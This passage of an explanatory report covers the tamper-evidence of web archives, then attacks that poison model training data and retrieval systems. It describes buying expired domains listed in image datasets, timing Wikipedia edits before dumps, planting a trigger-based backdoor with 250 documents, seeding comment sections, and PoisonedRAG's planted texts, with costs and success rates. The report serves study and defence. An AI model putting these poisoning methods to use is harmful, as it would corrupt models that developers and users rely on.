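Aturban and colleagues built a private web archive, named Michael's Evil Wayback, and altered a page in it to show what a dishonest operator could do. In August 2017 the archive's copy of a NASA page gave the level of carbon dioxide in the air as 406.31 parts per million. They changed the number in September, and in October the same snapshot, still labelled 17 July 2017, gave 270.31, which is lower than the level before industrialisation.

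An outsider could have noticed the first alteration by hashing the page's HTML in August and again in October, because the two hashes differed. The team then edited the image of a graph of past carbon dioxide levels and left the HTML alone, so the HTML's hash stayed the same. Only a combined hash of every file on the page, including images, style sheets and scripts, revealed this second change. But a combined hash also changes very often when nobody has tampered with anything.

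### 16,627 snapshots, replayed 39 times

In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) collected 16,627 snapshots from 17 public archives and replayed each one 39 times. The replays ran from 16 November 2017 to 11 January 2019, which is 422 days, although the abstract gives 442. The snapshots dated from every year between 1996 and 2017 and had 42 embedded files on average.

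The team used a real browser so each page's scripts ran. They hashed every file's content, its address in the archive and the headers that should stay constant, then combined the hashes in a Merkle tree. When the top hash changed, they could follow the tree down to the file responsible.

The team also tried to avoid false alarms. Most archives add a banner to a replayed page and rewrite its links, and the Wayback Machine writes the time of retrieval into the HTML, so no two replays of that HTML are identical. Many archives also supply the raw HTML the crawler received, and the team hashed that version where they could. They ignored anything that came from the live web.

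Even so, 14,707 snapshots (88.45 percent) produced more than one hash. About 40 percent had already changed by the second replay, two days after the first. Only 1,920 snapshots produced the same hash every time, while 2,670, about one in six of the whole sample, produced a different hash on every replay.

| Archive | Snapshots tested | Same hash every time | Different hash every time |
|---|---|---|---|
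| WebCite | 1,585 | 37.0% | 11.3% |
| Library of Congress | 1,594 | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Wayback Machine | 1,566 | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Archive.today | 1,396 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Arquivo.pt | 1,569 | 0.4% | 54.6% |
| Perma.cc | 182 | 0% | 0% |

WebCite came out best in these figures because it saved little or no JavaScript, which also made its pages look worse. Archive.today did badly partly because it runs under several domain names and kept switching between them in its own links. The figures are therefore not a ranking of the archives by honesty.

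### Why an untouched page changes

Scripts were the most common cause. In a snapshot of the US Fish and Wildlife Service's home page, a script selects the top picture at random, so a reader who reloads the page may see an eagle, then a tiger, then a mountain. A CNN snapshot from 2013 showed a thunderstorm icon on one visit in 2017 and a cloud on the next, because a script selected the icon using the current date.

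Another cause is that the archive fills gaps with the capture closest in time. The closest capture can change when the archive adds or loses files, or part of the archive is briefly unavailable. This usually affects pictures, but it can affect the page itself. In November 2017, the team asked the Wayback Machine for a church's home page as of August 2008 and got it. In December, the same address led to a capture from 2009 with different content.

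Checking an archived page sometimes changes it. On 17 November 2017 the team replayed a music site's article from 2014 that lacked an image. Their request prompted the Wayback Machine to fetch the image from the live web. The next day the article included the image, so the page's hash no longer matched.

Outside services and software upgrades can also change the hash of a replayed page. Perma.cc used Cloudflare, a service that sits between a site and its visitors, and Cloudflare disguised email addresses in the HTML to block spammers. It did this differently each time, even when the study team requested the raw page. In a case outside the study, the Wayback Machine could not properly replay captures of CNN's home page made after 1 November 2016. An upgrade fixed this some years later, and any hashes taken from the earlier replays would no longer have matched.

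An earlier talk on the same project, *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages* (Nelson, Weigle and colleagues, 2018), showed that a single stored file of Harvard's home page produced six different replays when opened through two versions of the Wayback software in three browsers.

### What a changed hash is worth

Suppose tampering always changes a snapshot's hash. Over the whole study, the hashes of about 88 percent of snapshots changed, and the changes the team traced had ordinary causes. A changed hash is therefore only about 1.13 times as likely for an altered snapshot as for an untouched one (1 divided by 0.8845). If one snapshot in 10,000 has been altered, a changed hash raises the chance that a given snapshot was altered to roughly one in 8,850. A second check after two days is more informative, because only 40 percent of untouched snapshots would have changed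 by then, but a changed hash still raises the chance only to about one in 4,000.

A hash that stays the same is much better evidence, because it almost rules out a change to the files that went into it. But the Wayback Machine briefly keeps copies of recently viewed pages, so hashes taken minutes apart may match only because they come from the same stored copy. In the 2017 tests, a CNN snapshot gave the same hash three times in four minutes, then a different one nearly an hour later. A hash can also stay the same because the archive keeps returning the same error. During three consecutive rounds of the long study, Perma.cc returned only error messages, which the comparison recorded as no change.

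Hashing only a replayed page's HTML misses altered images, but hashing everything raises many false alarms. Nelson and colleagues compare monitoring replayed pages by hash to car alarms, which go off so often that nobody calls the police. They don't expect a fix, because replay is working as its designers intended. Aturban and colleagues suggest a hashing method that accounts for how archives behave. For the Fish and Wildlife page, for example, a checker could accept any of three hashes. That would not work for the one snapshot in six that never produces the same hash twice.

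For an important page, it is better to keep the files as well as the hash. A visitor to the Evil Wayback who had only the August hash would know that something had changed, but one who had also saved the August page could point to the number that had changed. The Wikipedia editors who caught Archive.today had saved copies of the altered pages, which were more persuasive than hashes would have been.

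### Storing hashes in other archives

*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposed that outsiders compute the hashes and store them in several archives, so that a dishonest archive doesn't control them.

For each snapshot, the software writes a file called a manifest. It lists the snapshot's address and capture time, selected headers, two hashes of the raw HTML made with different functions, and the commands that produced them. A server publishes the manifest at an address that contains the manifest's hash, and the software then asks four archives to save that page. Later, a checker collects the saved manifests, except any held by the archive under suspicion, and compares the hashes they list with those recomputed from the snapshot. If an archive edits a manifest, the contents no longer match the hash in the manifest's address.

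Saving every manifest separately takes many requests, so the team also tried grouping 100 manifests into a block. Each block includes the hash of the block before it, much as Haber and Stornetta linked their receipts. For 1,000 Wayback Machine snapshots, separate manifests required 4,000 saved copies in four archives, while blocks required 20 copies in two. All 1,000 snapshots passed the check, which took an average of 6.65 seconds per snapshot with separate manifests and 1.49 seconds with blocks.

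The 2019 test hashed less of each page than the later study did, which helps explain its success. It covered only the raw HTML, over a shorter period, and left out the scripts and images that cause most of the trouble. It would have detected the altered carbon dioxide figure in the NASA page but not the altered graph.

Like a timestamp, a manifest protects a page only after someone makes it, so the team would ideally have archives publish manifests as soon as they capture a page. The archives were also not ready for heavy use. WebCite flagged the researchers' internet address as suspicious after 100 requests, and Perma.cc had to raise its free limit of ten pages a month for them. Even at Archive.today's speed of just under a second per manifest, a single program saving one for each of the Wayback Machine's trillion pages, one at a time, would take about 30,000 years.

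One of the four archives, Archive.today, now also looks like a poor choice because its operator later altered snapshots. The scheme can survive one bad archive, since its copy would differ from the others, but few archives save pages on request, so each loss matters. According to Aturban and colleagues, this and similar projects were still proofs of concept in 2023.

### Nelson and Rosenthal on what the tests show

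In April 2019, Michael Nelson, who worked on all these studies, gave a conference talk about how people could use web archives to spread false information. David Rosenthal, who had earlier argued that lost files matter more than faulty replay, criticised the talk in a series of posts.

In a 2019 post on DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal argued that an insider who rewrote stored pages would find it "tricky to do undetectably", because WARC files contain hashes. It would be easier to add a false page and change the archive's index to point to it. Nelson (2020), in *Guest Post*, a reply published on the same blog, called insider tampering "trivial". Ordinary users can't download the Wayback Machine's WARC files. One page in his example needed 103 files from 20 WARC files, and their hashes were available only through an interface meant for programmers. Above all, no independent party held those hashes,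 so nobody outside the archive could carry out a real audit.

Nelson's argument is stronger on this point. Rosenthal's own example supports it, because a false page added to the archive would also have a valid hash.

Rosenthal and Nelson also disagreed about what it means for a replay to vary. In the second post, DSHR's Blog's *Michael Nelson's CNI Keynote* (2019), Rosenthal maintained that no page has a single correct version, since a site may send something different to each visitor. A crawler can record only that a particular request from a particular machine received a particular string of bits. He wanted every web archive to give readers access to those bits, and thought that without it readers were in effect being asked to trust the archive blindly. Nelson answered that he was studying archived pages, which should not vary once saved. He cited his group's interim result that about one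 in six differed on every replay, even though the test used raw copies. He added that Rosenthal's rule would have excluded the Wayback Machine until late 2010, when it began to offer raw pages.

The replay experiments support each of them on a different question. They show that a reader cannot rely on seeing the same page twice, which was Nelson's concern, but not that the stored files changed. The 1,000 matching hashes from 2019 suggest that the raw HTML, at least, is fairly steady. The combined hash in the large study changed mainly because each replay gathered a different set of files. The distinction between replayed pages and stored files does little to help an outsider catch a dishonest archive, since that archive also controls what it hands out as raw.

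Rosenthal also objected to Nelson's experiment of passing a tweet from one archive to the next until little of it was left. He wrote that archives which modify pages on replay must exchange the raw captures instead. Nelson replied that ordinary people copy whatever address is in their browser, and that for a time such copies of copies were the only public versions of some of Joy Reid's old posts.

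### Sealing a capture when it is made

Ilya Kreymer, whose software is widely used in web archiving, commented on Rosenthal's third post, *Michael Nelson's CNI Keynote* (DSHR's Blog, 2019), that releasing raw WARC data with its hashes would be fairly cheap. Archives rarely do it because they need to be able to withhold particular records. He also described an early version of wabac.js, which replays WARC files entirely in the reader's browser, so they can inspect the replay software as well as the data.

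Webrecorder, the open-source project that Kreymer founded, developed this into a file format called WACZ. A WACZ file is a ZIP archive holding the WARC files of a capture, an index and a list of the pages. Because it is one ordinary file, people can copy it any number of times without losing anything. The signing procedure works like this:

1. The software hashes every file in the package, including the index, and writes the hashes into a list.
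2. It hashes the list. This single hash now covers the whole capture.
3. The archivist's software signs that hash. A person using Webrecorder's browser extension signs with a key created on their own computer, which can show that the same key signed two captures but not whose key it is. An organisation can instead sign with the key behind a certificate for its web domain, which ties the capture to whoever controlled that domain.
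4. For a domain signature, a time-stamping authority of the RFC 3161 kind stamps the result. Domain certificates last only months, and the stamp shows that the signature dates from when the certificate was still valid.

A checker recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and then tests the signature, the certificate and the stamp. The hashes cover the stored files rather than the page's appearance, so they still match even though the eagle, the tiger and the mountain can all appear on replay. Sealing the index along with the captures also blocks the attack that Rosenthal thought easiest.

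Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, which runs Perma.cc, used a similar method for a much larger collection. In February 2025, while US agencies were taking data offline under a new administration, it released a copy of the datasets listed on Data.gov, the federal government's data catalogue. The collection had more than 311,000 datasets and totaled about 16 terabytes.

The Lab's software downloaded the files that each catalogue entry linked to and kept the request and response headers in a WARC file. It put each dataset into a BagIt package, a format that libraries use for moving digital collections. Each package contains a list of SHA-256 hashes of the data files and a second list of hashes of the descriptive files, including the first list. The Lab signs the second list, and a time-stamping authority stamps the signature. Someone who gets a dataset from a stranger's copy of the collection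 can recompute both lists and check the signature and stamp with standard software, without trusting the stranger or asking Harvard.

Hashing and signing work better for datasets than for web pages. Nelson and colleagues noted that there would be no problem if archives held only isolated, static files such as images and PDFs. Independent copies of a dataset are also easier to compare. If another group downloaded the same spreadsheet from the agency in the same week, its hash should equal Harvard's, whereas two crawls of a news page almost never match. The main weakness is that the Lab did not always collect the data. Some catalogue entries link to a page describing the data, and for those the software saved only the page, so the package has a valid signature but lacks the data.

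Signatures can also help in court, perhaps more by identifying a witness than through their mathematics. *Web Archives As Evidence* (DSHR's Blog, 2018) points out that US appeals courts relied on a witness's testimony, not on hashes, in the 2018 decision and an earlier one in 2011. Rosenthal concludes that evidence resting on a public blockchain would face difficulty because there is no operator to cross-examine. A signed capture does lead to someone who can testify, if the signer used an identifiable key.

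### The archivist's word and the server's

A valid signature shows that the archivist vouches for a file, but not that the file is what the server sent. Suppose an activist saves the Marlow Bay notice, which reports 4 micrograms of lead, and changes the 4 to 14 before packaging the capture. The software then hashes the false page, the activist signs it, and an honest authority stamps it, so every check succeeds.

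The encrypted connection behind the browser's padlock also can't prove to a third party that a page came from the server. At the start of a connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the server and browser agree on secret keys. The server uses these keys to encrypt the page and to attach a code to each piece, which lets the browser detect any change on the way. Since only the server and browser have the keys, the person using the browser can be confident that the page came from the server. A third party can't, because the browser could have used the same keys to produce the same encrypted data and codes.

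Rosenthal's remedy used Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates issued to websites. A log issues a signed receipt for each certificate. Rosenthal wanted crawlers to collect these receipts, and archives to store them beside each page and show readers which logs had issued them. He thought this would establish "in a verifiable way" that the content came from the site, but the receipts cover only the certificate, not the page, and any visitor can obtain them. The activist could store genuine receipts next to the false 14. Receipts can protect an honest crawler from an impostor with a fraudulent certificate, and they are useful to readers who trust the archivist, but they don't protect readers from a dishonest archivist.

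TLSNotary, an open-source project, tries to remove that dependence by keeping the person who saves the page from holding all the secret keys too early. The archivist's computer and a second computer, the notary, act together as the browser, and the connection looks ordinary to the server. Each computer holds only a share of the keys, and they use multi-party computation to calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

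When the encrypted page arrives, the archivist must first commit to it, in effect by giving the notary a fingerprint of the data. The archivist receives the information needed to make a convincing fake only after this commitment, when it is too late to use it. The notary signs a statement of which server answered, when, and what the commitment was, without having read the page. The archivist can later publish the page with this statement, and anyone can check that they match.

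This method takes far more computing and network traffic than an ordinary page load. The average snapshot in the 2023 study had 42 embedded files, often from several servers, and a full proof would have to cover every connection. The method is reasonable for a single notice that may end up in court, but not for a crawler that saves 800 million pages a day. It also doesn't work for old captures, because the notary must take part in the original connection.

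Readers must also trust that the notary did not collude with the archivist. An archivist who secretly ran the notary would have both shares of the keys and could forge any page. Trusting the two not to collude is a smaller assumption than trusting the archivist alone, especially if the notary is an established organisation with no interest in the dispute.

A valid proof does not rule out cloaking. If the utility's server recognises the archivist's computer and sends a false 4, TLSNotary will correctly prove that the server sent a 4. But proofs do make cloaking riskier. If a resident obtained a proof of the 14 in the same hour, the utility could not easily dismiss either page as a forgery, whereas with two ordinary snapshots it could blame the archive for the difference.

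### Signatures from the publisher

The publisher could also sign the page itself. Kreymer hoped in 2019 that a proposal called Signed Exchanges, in which a website signs its own responses, would become part of web archiving. Content credentials, a newer and broader standard, attach a signed record of origin to a file. Their developers have been extending them from images to text. If the Marlow Bay utility signed its notice this way, an archived copy could carry evidence of who issued it, and the activist's 14 would fail the check.

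A publisher's signature would be the most direct evidence of attribution, but archives can use it only if publishers sign their pages and the signed data survive the capture. Archive.today keeps a reworked version of each page, so a signature over the original HTML would no longer match. Perma.cc's disguised email addresses would also have broken a signature, although nobody intended to deceive. A program that extracts a page's text for other uses is likely to drop the signature altogether.

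## Poisoning the web data that models are trained on

People who build a training corpus also copy web pages and trust the copies. In poisoning, an attacker exploits that trust by placing documents in the corpus to change how the finished model behaves. By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers about the damage that corrupted training examples can do, but most assumed that the attacker could get the examples into the corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could do this. The team, mostly from Google and ETH Zurich, found two ways and estimated that one would have cost $60.

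### Buying addresses that a dataset still lists

Developers use huge sets of captioned images to teach models to connect pictures with words. The publishers of these sets rarely distribute the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of about five billion links with captions, and the linked images would fill several hundred terabytes. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the publisher last looked at them.

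If the owner of a photography site lets its domain name expire, anyone can register the name and serve new pictures at the old photographs' addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and people who download the images later see different things at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list, but can choose domains whose images have useful captions. For example, someone who wanted a model to identify the Marlow Bay water tower as an apple would buy domains that used to host pictures of apples and serve pictures of the tower instead.

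The researchers simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images. For each of ten labels, they chose 1,000 images whose captions contained that label, about 0.00025 percent of the set, and replaced them with one unrelated picture. After training, the model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures. In a similar test, the poisoning made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. In each test, buying the domains that hosted the replaced images would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

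To see how common such domains are, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which ones were for sale.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
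| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M. Older lists are generally easier to poison, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, buying domains for less than $1,000 in total would have given an attacker control of 0.1 percent of its images.

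An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. The researchers bought six expired domains listed in each dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had done so. In Conceptual Captions, only one of the larger domains had both changed owners and begun serving different pictures, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. The team also found nothing in LAION-400M, but that search was weaker because they had only numerical summaries of the original images to compare with.

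### Editing Wikipedia just before a dump

Developers train models on Wikipedia dumps, so a malicious edit can enter the training data if it is in place when the dump program copies the article. The edit then stays in that dump permanently, even if editors soon revert it on the site. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment is unlikely to affect a training corpus. An attacker can instead time the edit for just before the article is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

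The timing was easy to predict. In 2022, dumps of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, taking nearly a day at almost the same pace each time. Wikimedia published the start times. Wikipedia also records when every edit happened, so comparing the edits that reached the last dump with those that just missed it shows roughly when the program copied each article. The attacker then calculates:

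predicted copy time = start of this dump + (copy time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

If the last dump began at midnight and reached the article on Marlow Bay at 9:40, and the new one begins at 0:20, the attacker can expect the new dump to copy the article at 10:00. The team's predictions were usually within 30 minutes of its best estimate of the true copy time, and that estimate was uncertain by about half an hour. An attacker could therefore place an edit within about an hour of the copy. About 32 percent of the reverts in the team's records came more than an hour after the bad edit.

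The published estimate of success is much lower, at 6.5 percent, because the researchers counted cautiously. For each article they worked out the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied it. They then multiplied two numbers:

success = (chance that the edit survives until the latest time) × (1 if the attacker makes it before the earliest time, otherwise 0)

Suppose the program copied the Marlow Bay article between 9:30 and 10:10. An edit at 9:20 counts as early enough but must survive 50 minutes, which about a third of bad edits do, so the article scores about 0.33. An edit at 9:40 scores zero, even though the program may have copied the article at 10:05. The researchers averaged the scores over all articles, shifted the attacker's timing earlier and later, and kept the best average, which was 0.065.

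The paper presents this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. Poisoning that much would require editing every article, and the authors concede that Wikipedia would block the accounts long before the attacker finished. They also chose the best timing shift with hindsight. The figure is more useful as an estimate of the odds for a single article. Someone who edits one chosen page once, shortly before it is copied, has about a one in fifteen chance of getting the edit into the copy, and can improve the odds by trying again after each revert.

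The team could check 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, and 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Their median rate was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is more predictable. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

### Hashes, delays and what publishers adopted

Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers defend against split-view poisoning by computing a SHA-256 hash of each image when they compile the list and publishing the hash beside the link. The downloading program hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match, including an attacker's replacement.

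The hash check also rejects pictures that a site has merely resized, cropped, recompressed or replaced with a sharper version. The team compared its 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have thrown out the other 1.8 million, and the search for attacks in the same dataset suggests that almost all of those changes were harmless. Aturban and colleagues' hashes of replayed pages raised false alarms for similar reasons, but here the developer loses a usable image with each one.

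A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes slightly, so checking against one would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes such hashes, but they offer little protection because attackers know how to alter a picture to match another picture's perceptual hash.

The publishers of Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets released SHA-256 hashes of the images after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION made the hashes optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Publishing hashes also isn't enough if download scripts don't check them. Two old sets of face pictures already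 had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each set checked them.

Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The authors replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked them. The reviewers were right that hashing is an old remedy, but many developers will decline to use it because it can mean losing up to two thirds of the data.

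The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order over a full day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about a tenth of a day, so random order would protect roughly 90 percent of articles from a single edit at an arbitrary time. Wikimedia could also hold each dump for a day and apply any reverts trusted editors make in that time. This would catch 90 percent of bad edits, compared with about 50 percent for a five-minute wait. Neither change would stop a subtle false statement that editors never notice.

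Wikimedia staff acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. Wikimedia (2026) decided in January to publish new content exports, stop the mid-month dump and retire most of the old full-text files. It gave stability as the reason and didn't mention random ordering or a delay for review. A monthly schedule gives attackers fewer opportunities but doesn't make the remaining ones harder to predict. The old system still produces the file of current articles, and the 2022 timing estimates may not apply to the new exports. Wikimedia supplies SHA-256 hashes with the new files, but a file that includes a malicious edit still matches its hash.

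A developer training on a Wikipedia dump that is a few weeks old can find and remove the edits that have since been reverted. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so developers can do this without waiting for Wikimedia to act.

### Common Crawl as archive and source

Image datasets are often distributed as lists of links, but most of the text for language models comes from Common Crawl's WARC files. Unlike the Wayback Machine, Common Crawl lets anyone download these files. It says it holds over 250 billion pages in 10 petabytes, and its October 2026 crawl added 2.16 billion pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

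Developers who use these files are safe from split-view attacks on past crawls. They receive the bytes that the crawler stored, so buying a domain in December does not change the October files.

Common Crawl says its archive files are immutable, so it cannot edit them after publication. It said this in response to an investigation by The Atlantic, which accused it of misleading publishers who had asked it to delete their articles. The investigation found that the storage system had recorded no changes to content files since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl denied misleading anyone. It says it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its indexes, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. However, a headline in Piracy Monitor's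 *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl removed 2 million Dutch news articles. This is consistent with Common Crawl's account if it only hid the articles in its indexes, but if it deleted the records, the files are not immutable.

Whoever controls the storage could still rewrite a file, but a secret change would risk discovery because many other people have copies. Common Crawl counts more than 10,000 research papers that cite its data, and any researcher who kept an old file could compare its hash with the current one. At most web archives, outsiders can't check this way whether a file has changed.

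However, fixity also preserves poisoned text. Suppose the Marlow Bay utility moves to a new web address and lets its old one lapse. Somebody buys the old address and posts a notice reporting 4 micrograms of lead instead of 14, and the next crawl saves it. The record accurately captures the forged page and its hash matches, so every developer who downloads it gets the same false number. Because Common Crawl doesn't edit old files, the notice remains in that crawl even after the utility recovers its address. Developers have to filter it out themselves, and those who have already trained on it can't easily remove its effect.

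Carlini and colleagues see no simple defence for this kind of data. Nobody holds a trusted original of the whole web to compare hashes with, no editors review changes, and a page may legitimately change beyond recognition between crawls. They suggest trusting a statement only if it appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but a group that runs many of its own, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, could do this with little difficulty.

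### The 250-document study

Until 2025, most poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, often 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poison for larger models, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

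The team built a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens (words or parts of words) picked at random. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

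The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text for each of these eight combinations of model size and text length, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

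The researchers compared each model's output on 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the output had visibly deteriorated. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack never reliably worked. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 600-million-parameter model showed the smallest rise, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison.

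The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. To poison 0.1 percent of that data, an attacker would have had to place about 155,000 such documents. The team's explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which roughly offsets the smaller share of poisoned text in their larger training sets.

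The researchers also resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished chatbots to answer harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

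### What the 250 documents leave unshown

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than readers may draw from the headline number. The researchers put the poison straight into the training data rather than publishing it on the web, so it did not have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. Anthropic notes that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data, not by how many examples they needed. It is also unclear whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

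The implanted behaviour, producing gibberish after a rare trigger, was also very easy to learn. Ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so little in the training data works against it. A false lead reading for Marlow Bay would have to compete with every page that gives the true one. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can change a model's answers about a well-documented subject.

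Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies what AI agents do rather than what chatbots write, overstates the evidence in crediting Souly and colleagues' 250-document study with showing that such behaviour survives later training. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters that had been trained on less text than usual.

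Anthropic defended publishing the result by arguing that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, since the attacker must commit to the documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This is true if developers know what to look for, but other researchers have shown that an attacker can teach a model to respond to a trigger that never appears in the training text, so a search for suspicious phrases would not find it.

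### From a comment box to a corpus

Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, studied how an attacker could get poisoned text into training data, a step that Souly and colleagues had skipped. Carlini and colleagues had shown how to do this through Wikipedia, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. (Souly and colleagues estimate that poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would poison 0.27 percent of an earlier Dolma. That implies Wikipedia supplied about 4 percent of its text, which is hard to reconcile with the newer figure, even allowing for different versions and long articles.) Graf and colleagues looked instead at the comment sections of ordinary websites, where a stranger can add text without buying or hacking anything.

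They took 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl and estimated how many could carry an attacker's comment all the way into a corpus:

1. About 3.4 percent of the pages had comments.
2. When the team replaced real comments with its own, 71.9 percent survived the conversion from HTML to plain text.
3. Of the pages that carried them, 5.5 percent passed the filters used for Dolma 3. These remove pages that break simple rules about length or repetition, pages not in English, and pages of low quality.

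Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 by 0.055 gives 0.0013, or 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which an automated program could easily do.

This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The team tested posting only on its own installations of WordPress, which runs 85 percent of the pages with comments, and real sites often have spam filters or moderators. The 6,300 comments would also be much smaller than Souly and colleagues' documents, since the test comments averaged 37.5 words, although an attacker could write longer ones.

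Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not work for poisoning because they load through scripts, which Common Crawl does not run when it saves a page.

The researchers then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model found a sentence favouring the attacker's company more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50 percent. The largest model scored as follows:

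| Poison as share of training text | After first training | After chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before chatbot training, the model took on the bias easily, even at the lowest dose. For this model, that was about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document study. Reaching that dose with 37.5-word comments would take roughly 10,000 surviving comments, which means posting more than 250,000. Chatbot training then removed most of the bias, and removed more of it in larger models. Commercial models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, so if that trend continues, this kind of poisoning should have little effect on them. The trend is suggestive at best, because the experiment covered only three pairs of companies and one recipe for chatbot training.

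An attacker also faces a tradeoff between kinds of poison. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose. So the poison with the best evidence of lasting through chatbot training is the easiest to remove beforehand, while the false claims that survive rewriting seem to fade later.

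Languages with little text online are more exposed to poisoning, because a modest number of comments makes up a larger share of the training data in those languages. Developers who publish their sources and filters, as Dolma's do, also let attackers test text against those filters before posting it.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Site owners could require accounts and limit how fast people can comment. Developers could also compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. This would work only for pages that the crawler has visited more than once. Common Crawl collects a few billion pages a month from a list of over a trillion addresses, so many pages will have no earlier copy.

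## Planted documents in systems that search before they answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems are easier to attack than training data because an attacker only has to place a document where the system searches, which is often the open web.

### The two halves of a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described the first attack of this kind designed to make a system give a chosen answer to a chosen question. The target systems had a database of short texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns the question and every text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's (five in most of the tests). The model answers from those texts.

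A planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it ranks among the five texts retrieved, and the generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. These can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer, while a persuasive false paragraph may rank below genuine ones.

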